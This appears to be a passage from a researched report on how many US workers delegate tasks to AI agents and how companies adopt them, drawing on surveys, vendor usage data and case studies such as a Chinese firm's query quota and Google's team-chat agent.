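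If this fear were the main cause, people should use AI most where managers can see them, and less once the pressure stops. Duolingo would be a good test if it published how much its staff used AI before and after it withdrew its review rule. Fear should also matter less to people without a manager, although a self-employed designer may worry about clients instead.

Microsoft's respondents gave other reasons too. Among the AI users, 66% said AI let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have done a year before. People may flatter themselves when answering such questions, but it would be strange to dismiss these answers and accept the ones about fear from the same survey.

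Fear can also hold delegation back. In that survey, 45% said it felt safer to focus on current goals than to redesign their work with AI, and only 13% said their employer rewarded such redesign even when it missed its targets. Someone in this position might often and visibly ask an assistant for drafts but never trust an agent with a whole report, in which case fear would spread talk of delegation more than delegation itself.

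Even mistaken forecasts can change what people do. Borup, Brown and colleagues argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that expectations about a technology help to produce it. A promise attracts investment and allies, and once enough people believe it, staying out begins to look risky. They also observed that people at some distance from the research are often more certain about its future than the researchers are. Something like this happened when a trade publication repeated Microsoft's hedged 2025 forecast as a certainty.

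In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft predicted that employees would manage agents. Customers set some up, and in the next year's report Microsoft presented the growth in active agents as evidence of the change. The prediction may have helped make itself true by persuading software firms to build agents and managers to allow them.

But the numbers would have looked much the same if managers had ignored the forecast and simply noticed that the tools were improving. Separating the two explanations would require comparing companies that had access to the same tools but held different beliefs about the future. If the believers took up agents no faster than the doubters, expectations would have added little. Widely believed promises also sometimes fail, and Borup and colleagues considered the disappointment that follows. Companies can put money and pilot projects into an agent because they expect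 it to work, but their expectations don't make it any better at noticing that the northern region is missing from a report.

### The case that the description is accurate

People's motives for calling delegation normal don't affect whether it is. If it were, vendors would still say so, and sensible employers would have good reasons to copy one another. The best argument for the description therefore starts with tasks rather than motives.

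The claim is that employees now hand over parts of their jobs to agents, which need to be good enough only at some parts. Very few people claim that an agent can do a whole office job. Brand and Burnham, who sell no AI tools, expected this delegation before the latest results. They wrote that high scores on GDPval and similar tests would mean a shift "away from manual execution and toward delegating work to AI", but not that AI could do entire jobs. People would spend more time planning and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. Since then the best score on the Remote Labor Index has roughly quadrupled.

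The average scores may understate how quickly habits can change. Hong and colleagues think that an agent which meets two-thirds of the requirements saves little work, because a person must find and repair the rest. Once it meets all of them, people hand over the task. On this view, use of agents for a given task should stay low for a long time and then jump, and an office might go from delegating almost nothing to delegating a dozen routine jobs within a year without any single dramatic advance. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. In January 2026, the company reported that 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. These figures count occupations, though, so a job can qualify even if few of the people in it use AI.

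The argument is strongest for tasks that come with clear instructions and the right files, and tests cover only part of the remaining work. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that makes such tests, matched 29 sets of AI tests to official descriptions of American jobs and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. In office and administrative work, 21 of 51 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The map leaves out tests that models have already mastered, so AI's proven range is wider than these figures show. Still, most of what office workers do has no published score, and the belief that agents can handle it rests on experience or extrapolation.

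### Organisations may set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this and reach a different conclusion. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. Their essay announces a new research organisation, STABL, to study these bottlenecks.

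Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with two others. Technological determinists, among whom they count many AI chief executives, expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Defenders of the status quo treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want AI to fit around them. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Determinists ignore the trials, while defenders of the status quo point them out but go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

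In an office, the trials correspond to the work of fitting the agent in. Buying one for the sales coordinator may take an afternoon, but somebody then has to decide what its instructions are, what it can access and who answers for its mistakes. The head of sales may have to stop asking for small changes by telephone on Friday morning. A more capable model helps with some of this, but it can't settle a disagreement between two departments about what counts as a sale. On this account, "new normal" is premature because few of the many companies that have bought the tools have rearranged the work.

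Kapoor and Narayanan had already used "normal" in a different sense in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and contrasted the view of AI as a normal technology with the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species. A technology can be normal in this sense even if hardly anyone uses it at work.

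Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI's results agree in part, because the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with this claim. Its projects include advertisements and interior designs, which human reviewers mark, and the scores are rising fast from a low base. The gap could still be growing if performance on checkable tasks is rising even faster.

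Even OpenAI's non-technical departments switched to an agent within months, much faster than one would expect if organisations always change slowly. But OpenAI sells the agent, so its staff faced few of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind, which makes this only a partial test of the wider argument. Stronger evidence against their account would be an old insurance company that installed a better model, kept its procedures and gained as much as competitors that had reorganised.

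Microsoft's survey seems to support Kapoor and colleagues. Organisational factors such as culture and support from managers accounted for 67% of the impact that AI users reported, and individual factors such as mindset for 32%. But the same people rated both their workplace and the benefits of AI, and someone who likes their employer may well rate both highly. The result is also useful to Microsoft, whose report ends by offering executives guidance on reorganising a company around agents.

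## How many people delegate work to AI?

About half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, a third use it several times a week and a sixth use it every day. Fewer of them delegate work to it, since much of this use is asking questions or getting help with a draft. The number who delegate is hard to estimate because most surveys cover whether people use AI but not what they delegate to it, and AI companies have records of delegation only for their own customers.

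### What workers report

As of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator (2026). Two in five of the 53% use it less than a few times a week. Gallup, a polling company that also markets AI services to employers, surveys a random sample of adults from a panel it recruits itself.

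Daily AI use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. The high rate in their own industry may partly explain why technology executives confidently call delegation normal.

When Gallup first asked about AI in 2023, 21% of workers used it at least occasionally. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly half did by autumn 2025, and that 12% used it daily. Since then, the share of workers using AI has risen by only a few percentage points while daily use has grown by a third, so recent growth has come largely from people using AI more often.

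Three economists run another long series, the Generative AI Adoption Tracker, which surveys employed Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45.2% said yes in May 2026, up from 33.3% in the summer of 2024. Gallup's total is probably higher because it counts AI of any kind and includes people who use it a few times a year, who might answer no when asked whether they "use" it. The two series agree better on regular use. In the tracker, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job at least once in the past week.

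### Two and a half hours a week

The tracker also estimates that 6.3% of all work hours involved AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. That is about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

Few workers actually have such a week, because the average includes everyone who did not use AI at all, and they count as zero. If the same hours belong only to the 39.2% who used it that week, their share is about 16%, or nearly six and a half hours each. This assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. (Respondents put the time AI saved them at 2.2% of all work hours, which is 53 minutes for the average worker.)

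These minutes are less precise than they look. Respondents choose from brackets, and the tracker takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). Suppose the sales coordinator works five days a week and uses AI for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. Her total could be anywhere from 75 minutes to five hours, and the tracker would record just over three hours. If her use rose from 55 minutes a day to 65, she would move into the bracket for one to four hours, and her recorded total would quadruple to twelve and a half hours. Errors like this partly cancel out across thousands of people, so the series is better for following a trend than for describing one person's week.

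Delegation is also hard to measure in hours, because the economists ask how long people spent "actively using" AI. If the coordinator takes five minutes to instruct an agent and ten to read its report, she has used AI for fifteen minutes, even if the report used to take her two hours. As people delegate more, the share of hours spent using AI could level off or even fall while AI does more of the work.

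AI's share of work hours is rising so far. In computer and mathematical jobs, where agents are most common, it reached 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026, or about six hours of a 40-hour week. It was 11.9% a year earlier and 9.7% two quarters earlier, so a single quarter's jump in this group deserves some caution.

### Work that used to go to a person

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos came closer to asking about delegation. In July 2026 they surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks, such as analyzing data and maintaining records. For each task, they asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of something that the respondent or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one task, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). With a sample this size, the true figure could easily be two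 or three percentage points higher or lower.

Data analysis was the most common task, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%. The 20% figure is much higher because it includes anyone who said yes to at least one of the ten tasks.

In its headline, Epoch AI says that these workers delegate to AI "instead of other humans", which is narrower than delegation as a whole. If the coordinator always made the Friday report herself and now gives it to an agent, she would answer no, because she never gave it to another person. But if a team of ten replaced one contractor with an AI tool, all ten could answer yes, even those who have never used the tool. The 20% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many people delegate to AI.

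Epoch AI also asked how much of each task AI performed. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% said AI did most or all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% of the people who do it gave AI most or all of the work. Respondents kept 66% of AI's output with minor edits or none, but used only 6% unchanged.

Gallup found that 32% of employees use AI several times a week. That is a rough upper limit on the share who delegate work to it that often, because some people may not recognise the AI built into their ordinary software. Many of the 32% only ask questions or request drafts, so the share who regularly hand over whole tasks is probably well below a third.

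Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The survey asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation AI regularly helped them complete. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI for their job. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

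A person's job was a poor predictor of whether they used AI. Some workers used it for many tasks while others doing similar work used it for none, and age, education and sex explained little of the difference. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks, so the economists suspected that learning the tools takes effort but then helps with other tasks.

### Why companies seem to lag behind their staff

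Surveys of businesses give much lower figures. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 24.6% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share had stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

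Estimates of AI use can differ widely and all be correct, depending on whether they count businesses or workers. In a hypothetical town with nine shops of four people each and an insurance company with 264 staff, if only the insurer uses AI, then 10% of businesses use it, but 88% of the town's workers are employed by a business that does. If a third of the insurer's staff use AI themselves, that is 29% of the town's workers.

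The United States shows a similar but less extreme pattern. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of the workforce. They also use AI the most. Gallup confuses employees with organisations when it restates a finding that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI as "49% of U.S. organizations".

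Several surveys ran within a few months of each other in the winter of 2025–26, so the passage of time explains little of the difference between their results.

| What the survey counted | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 18% |
| Employees whose firm used AI | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their job | Workers, to the tracker | 41% |
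| Employees whose firm used language models | Executives, to the Atlanta Fed | 54% |
| Employees whose firm used AI | Executives, to the Atlanta Fed | 78% |

The 32% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the Bureau's own survey, with each firm weighted by its number of employees. The other results are in Allen's note.

Allen thinks the choice of unit and the mix of firms in each sample are probably the biggest reasons for the differences. The Census paper suggests they only partly explain them. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, but the executives' figure for what should be the same quantity is 78%, which leaves 46 points for other causes.

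Allen suggests several reasons why surveys of AI use differ. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which may have given the impression that only substantial use counts. Around a tenth of its respondents also said they did not know whether their business used AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to say that their company uses it. Allen notes that the pressure was probably the opposite a few years ago, when companies worried about security and had reason to play down their use.

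The Bureau's 32% is also lower than the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI themselves. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that many people used AI at firms that did not. Some of them were probably using *shadow AI*, tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval, and others may have worked for businesses whose survey respondent didn't know they used AI. Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how many executives report that their firms use AI, but this reasoning holds only if the executives are right.

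The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice in a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the programmer and blogger Willison, shows how this affected the results. In September 2025, about 12% of businesses with at least 250 employees said they used AI in producing goods or services. In November the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and by February the share was about 30%. Much of that increase came from the new wording, so a chart joining the two sets of figures would overstate the growth in adoption. Under the new wording, the share at these large businesses reached 40.7% by early October 2026, compared with 23.3% at businesses with one to four employees.

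Since 19 October the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because a presidential order required agencies to use that name. The question includes a note that SI used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses answering "do not know" then rose. The early October figures are therefore a safer basis for comparison than later ones.

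Payment records suggest wider adoption. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data apparently come from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. If so, they cover only Ramp's customers, who are likely to use more digital tools than the average plumbing business or restaurant.

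Light use extends beyond American workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### What OpenAI's records show

Usage records avoid the problems of memory and wording. Johnston and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. They counted its users and used automated classifiers to sort a sample of requests by task, so no researcher read the messages. They compared people with personal accounts, people whose organisation pays for a Business or Enterprise plan, and OpenAI's workers. The results below are for the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

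| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Nearly all | 99.8% |

An active user is anyone who used ChatGPT or Codex at least once in that time. Employees who used neither are not counted, so the share of all staff at these organisations who use an agent must be lower than 17.3%.

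The two columns differ because people generate far more text with Codex than with ChatGPT. In the organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with ChatGPT. Among personal accounts, the ratio was at least twenty. This is partly because agents run for a long time, and partly because early adopters of agents tend to be heavy users anyway.

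Different measures of agent use can give very different results. If nine people on a team of ten each generate 1,000 tokens with ChatGPT, and the tenth generates 1,000 with ChatGPT and 20,000 with Codex, only 10% of the team uses Codex, but it accounts for two-thirds of the team's tokens. There is a similar gap in the real data. In the organisations that Johnston and colleagues could analyse by job title, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex's share of all engineers' tokens combined was 88.3%. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

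The share of users is a better measure of how many people delegate than the share of tokens, which is more useful for finding out where AI companies' computers are busiest. Agents now produce most of the AI output among OpenAI's business customers, even though five in six people using its products at work had not opened the agent all month.

In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of Codex users in organisations never had two agents working at once. At OpenAI, the figure was only 10.7%, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point. Even there, the median employee's agents ran for a combined total of only 2.5 hours on 11 June.

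The number of users grew fastest among people who do not write software. It rose 137-fold among personal accounts and 189-fold in organisations after August 2025, when there were hardly any. According to The Next Web, they made up about a fifth of Codex's five million weekly users by June 2026, or roughly a million people. Some of them were planning holidays or managing their own finances.

### Marking its own homework

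The Next Web complains that every number comes from the seller. It also objects, largely mistakenly, that the study leaves out whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. Johnston and colleagues write that the rapid switch in departments such as legal and recruiting coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions. They call OpenAI "an unusually favorable environment" and say its usage is not representative of a typical organisation.

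The lack of outside verification matters more for some figures than for others. OpenAI had little reason to invent the finding that fewer than one in a hundred personal users had tried its agent in the past month. The language model's estimates of how long each request would have taken a person are easier to doubt, because they make the product look good. The Next Web also points out that token counts measure how much people use AI, not the value of the results.

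The disagreement is about how much OpenAI's staff can tell us about everyone else. Johnston and colleagues present the staff's use of AI as an example of what use may look like elsewhere once the obstacles are gone. But many of those obstacles, such as confidential client files, limited budgets and managers who don't trust the software, may be permanent in other workplaces. So although OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters took up an agent quickly, that is little reason to expect a hospital's billing office to do the same.

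### Inside 1,764 organisations

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary workplaces, again using OpenAI's data and involving several of the same researchers. It examines 1,764 organisations six months after each bought ChatGPT Enterprise, and 17.4 million messages that their staff sent. More than half of the active users wrote documentation or other technical text with ChatGPT in a given week. Technical staff were only about 11% of active users at the average organisation, and executives about 9%. Trainees and others early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

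These figures can't show what share of accountants or salespeople use ChatGPT, because the researchers know how many people in each role used it but not how many the organisation employs. They also sorted messages by subject, so requests to fix one sentence of a contract and to write the whole contract could fall into the same category. The customers are also unusually large. Among listed US companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at companies that had not bought it.

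Up to March 2026, when these data end, the organisations' tokens came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT rather than Codex. By June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' tokens, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). A minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of this change. Over roughly the same period, the top tenth of customers went from 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical customers to 8.3 times as many, so many typical firms may have changed their habits very little.

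### Thirteen exchanges or one

In January, Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, reported that 52% of use on the company's site was collaborative. A later edition, with data up to early June 2026, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the translation, while building a website scores high because the user leaves many choices open.

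Anthropic found that people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code, its programming agent, than in its chat and Cowork products for 26 of the 31 kinds of output it compared. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that came from people handing over more of the same kind of task, and the rest came from people doing different tasks. In the clearest example, a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one instruction in Claude Code.

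Opus, then Anthropic's more capable line, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. This doesn't fully explain why Claude Code users delegated more, because a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. The product itself may lead people to delegate more, or people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code. Anthropic can't separate these explanations using its records, because nobody assigned users to one product or the other.

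It is also hard to tell from records like these which conversations are for work. On weekdays, about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations were personal. Companies often have to infer a user's occupation from the conversation, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that such methods put too many chats into generic activities that dozens of occupations share. For example, an email about a late delivery could come from a sales coordinator, a warehouse manager or a customer.

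## How do companies bring AI tools into daily work?

Companies tend to adopt AI tools in one of three ways. Managers choose a process and automate it, employees experiment and share what works, or the company reorganizes jobs around the tool. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) groups its findings into these three categories. Its researchers held 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including start-ups built around AI, century-old manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking firms. Interviewees described nearly 300 uses of AI.

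All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, so the study leaves out companies that never bought Claude or tried it and cancelled. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) says the researchers chose the firms for variety and did not try to represent the whole economy. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". The study is therefore a poor guide to how common each route is. It is more useful on what goes wrong, since Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how often its customers' staff resist its product.

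### When managers automate a process

One customer introduced an agent that checks documents against the company's approval rules. Managers hoped that the human reviewers would work twice as fast, and they cut planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. But they struggled to persuade the reviewers to take on twice the work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an account of the study on a Chinese news site. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers considered handing out gift cards to encourage reviewers to work faster.

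The reviewers had little to gain from working faster, because it would mainly bring them more documents and fewer colleagues. The slower reviewers may also have been doing a better job, since ten minutes is enough time to read the document and someone who takes two may just be agreeing with the agent.

Managers who automate from above also need help from the people whose jobs they are automating, because usually only those experts can write the agent's instructions, lay out the steps and judge the results. One employee told the researchers that cooperating would be like building their own coffin. An expert who feels this way could withhold information without openly refusing to help. A sales coordinator, for example, could describe how she makes her Friday report but leave out that the northern region always sends its figures late. The agent would then get the report wrong, and her managers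 might blame the software.

AI also makes it easier to monitor employees. Huxiu describes supervisors who start the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, and who can ask about a dip in a particular hour. An engineering executive said employees now have to make their work clear to the boss's agent as well as to the boss. According to Faisal, top-down projects can provoke reactions such as fear of surveillance and job insecurity.

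Five of the 58 companies dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI, while two laid people off because AI had taken over their jobs.

### When staff experiment

In other companies, employees introduce the tools themselves. A former airport operations manager used AI to build software that tracks vehicles. At a chemical plant, a quality inspector with no programming experience made a program that monitors filtration rates. Anthropic's researchers were able to categorise about 100 pieces of AI-built software. Of these, 80% automated something people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents, and the other 20% replaced existing software.

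As at APEX in 1981, someone has to maintain these programs after they are built. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a hiring dashboard with AI, but gave up after working out the cost. A ready-made product cost $30 to $100 a month, and the firm couldn't expect its hiring manager to work as a software engineer too. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's screens into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. Both companies were probably right to decline, even though AI could do what they wanted.

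Enthusiasts can also create work for their colleagues. Huxiu describes "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that take seconds to send and much longer to understand. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

Staff-led adoption works for a company only if people share what they learn, and some don't want to. Two partners at a law firm called in a legal assistant to find out how he wrote his AI prompts, because his letters were better than his colleagues'. He didn't want to tell them or anyone else, since his method gave him an advantage.

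Other employees don't reveal how much time AI saves them because they want to keep it for themselves. One executive found staff reluctant to say so because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking the dog. A private-equity manager suspected that some people at the fund's portfolio companies were working half days. Both accounts come from bosses, who may be wrong about their staff's motives or hours.

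Staff might hide their gains from AI because, in the study, most of the benefits went to the company. Among the uses of AI whose benefits interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. About half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, and the rest improved products and services or created new ones. Only 7% of uses helped employees directly, 6% by making the work less tedious and 1% by giving them more rest. That 1% is at most three cases, since there were fewer than 300 uses in all. The real share that gave employees more rest may be higher, because people who hide spare time from their manager may not mention it to their supplier's researchers either, even in an anonymous interview.

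Suppose the coordinator cuts the time her report takes from three hours to twenty minutes. Telling the head of sales may get her a second report to write. If she says nothing, she keeps the time, but four coordinators in other offices go on making their reports by hand. The company would probably gain more by letting her keep an hour or two of the saved time in return for sharing her method, but she would have to trust it not to take that time back next quarter.

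### Quotas, leaderboards and reviews

To get staff using AI, firms increasingly track its use and count it in performance evaluations, and some set a minimum, according to *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong. The study gives several reasons why people may not use a tool that would help them: learning it takes time and effort, established routines are comfortable, and employees who show how well AI does their job may fear losing that job. A mandate can get people to learn the tool, but it won't reassure those who are afraid for their jobs.

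Employees respond differently depending on how their employer measures their AI use. A monthly quota of questions gives them no reason to ask more once they have met it. A leaderboard of token use, like the one at Meta, has no upper limit, and an employee can climb it by having an agent reread a large folder every hour. A question in a performance review, as in Shopify's memo, leaves more to the manager, who may notice padding or, with poor judgement, reward whoever talks about AI most.

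The technology industry calls it "tokenmaxxing" when employees inflate their AI use to look good. Press reports had shown that this happens but not how much, so Gong and colleagues set out to measure it.

### Two hundred questions a month

MedTech Corp is the name used in one paper for a medical-device company in China with around 9,000 staff and 46 branches. The company built an AI assistant on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained it further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. On 1 March 2025, MedTech Corp opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, including sales, research and administrative staff, who used it through a chat window. In one of the paper's examples, a salesperson uses it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

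In the first month, only 14.8% of employees asked the company's AI tool anything. On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered each of the 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and, if they continued, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order to use the tool led many employees to try it. In April, 31.2% of employees used it for the first time, and another 9.1% did in May. Including earlier users, 55% had used it, so nearly half the staff had apparently not asked it a single question after two months of compulsory use.

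Employees who used the tool aimed for 200 queries. Among them, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% submitted no more than 220. They submitted few queries in the first half of the month and many as the deadline approached. Of all queries, 31% were unrelated to work or repeated, word for word, one the employee had already submitted that month.

That share probably understates the padding. The test for repeats would miss anyone who changed a word or two before asking again, and a question about a product manual would pass the language model's sorting by topic even if the employee had no use for the answer. A few repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better reply, but the repeats clustered near the deadline. People have long gamed targets this way. Lee and colleagues mention research on warehouse workers who play "work games" that undermine a metric while appearing to comply with it.

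Branches reported that staff found 200 queries hard to produce, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without first looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches read the memo differently. Nineteen switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year.

The confusion let the researchers compare, in any given month, employees in branches that had and had not lowered the target, while allowing for lasting differences between individuals. The lower target reduced use by an average of 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. The number of genuine work queries barely changed, and the most work-related kind became more common. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only group with individual results.

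The rise in sales is surprisingly large. If a padded query takes a minute, even a salesperson who went from 200 queries to 100 would save less than two hours a month, or about 1% of working time. Gong and colleagues think employees moved from padding queries to more valuable use, which could have raised sales beyond the effect of the time saved. The padding was also concentrated at the end of the month, when salespeople may have been trying to close deals. Or perhaps the branches that acted quickly on a memo were better run and improved other things too. Sales in the two groups of branches had followed similar paths before the switch, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

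The study compares a high target with a lower one, so it can't show whether 100 queries a month was better than no target. The original order applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the people who first used the tool in April might have tried it anyway, since it was only a month old. The study gives much stronger evidence that usage counts can mislead. In the spring of 2025, MedTech Corp could truthfully have announced that the share of its staff who had tried AI had more than tripled in two months, even though almost a third of the queries were padding.

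### Rearranging the jobs

Customers in Anthropic's study generally valued AI most when it came with larger changes to how people worked. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so one person could take a product from idea to release. Others merged sales roles, so one employee now finds a customer, makes the sale and looks after the account.

A smaller change can be enough. A project manager at a construction firm used to phone each building site every morning for progress reports and compile them for the client. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about more important problems with the project. This case resembles the coordinator's Friday report, except that the employer had decided how the saved time would be used.

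These ratings should be read with the same caution as Microsoft's similar finding, because interviewees reported both how valuable a use was and how much had changed around it, and the result favours the seller's commercial interests. Another reason for caution is that companies may reorganise only around tools that have already proved useful.

Some start-ups have gone much further. One spends 90% of its operating budget on AI tokens and 10% on people. Anthropic presents itself as another example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The agents' hours had overtaken the employees' only in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

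The ratio is weak evidence of who does most of the work, because an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. But it does mean employees have far more output to deal with. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier. That is nearly nine hours of a 40-hour week, while reading everything would take twenty, so much of the output probably goes unread.

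Employees have built tools to track what their agents are doing. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in 80% of stalled Claude sessions, the agent is waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which can add to these delays.

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, as it came out shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. Anthropic's workplace is no more typical than OpenAI's, but other companies that use agents heavily will probably also get more output than their staff can read, since employees at a bank, for example, can't read faster than those at Anthropic.

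### An agent in the group chat

In all these arrangements, somebody is clearly in charge of the tool, but that is less clear when an agent belongs to a whole team and acts without being asked. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent at a large technology company. They all work at Google and include the agent's developers, but a separate group of researchers conducted and analysed the interviews without giving the developers access to the raw data.

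The agent, which the paper calls Team Agent, had its own account and took part in the team's chats, documents and bug tracker much as a colleague would. Anyone could ask it to do things like summarise a discussion they had missed. Without being asked, it could also file a bug report based on the chat, schedule a meeting it inferred the team needed, or suggest that people take a derailing argument elsewhere. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it produced over 11,000 responses, or roughly five per team per working day.

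The researchers interviewed 17 people in 11 of those teams, deliberately including some who disliked Team Agent. They found that, despite its broad technical abilities, the agent struggled with the unwritten rules of teamwork, which disrupted people's work. This could easily happen when someone complains in a chat that a page is slow, because they may want a bug report or may just be venting. Similarly, before suggesting that a discussion move elsewhere, a colleague would consider who is arguing, who else is reading and whether the team usually settles things this way. Most teams have never written any of this down, so giving the agent access to all their documents wouldn't solve the problem.

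People also had no settled idea of what Team Agent was. Each user worked out separately how to treat it, what it should stay out of, and where it stood in the organisation. Its developers had deliberately added to the uncertainty by instructing it to be friendly and sociable so that people would engage with it as a teammate. Researchers also use the word "teammate" loosely. Qadri and colleagues cite a review of 53 experiments on teams of people and AI, which found that nearly half of the research on AI "teammates" concerned something closer to an assistant, where a person starts every exchange.

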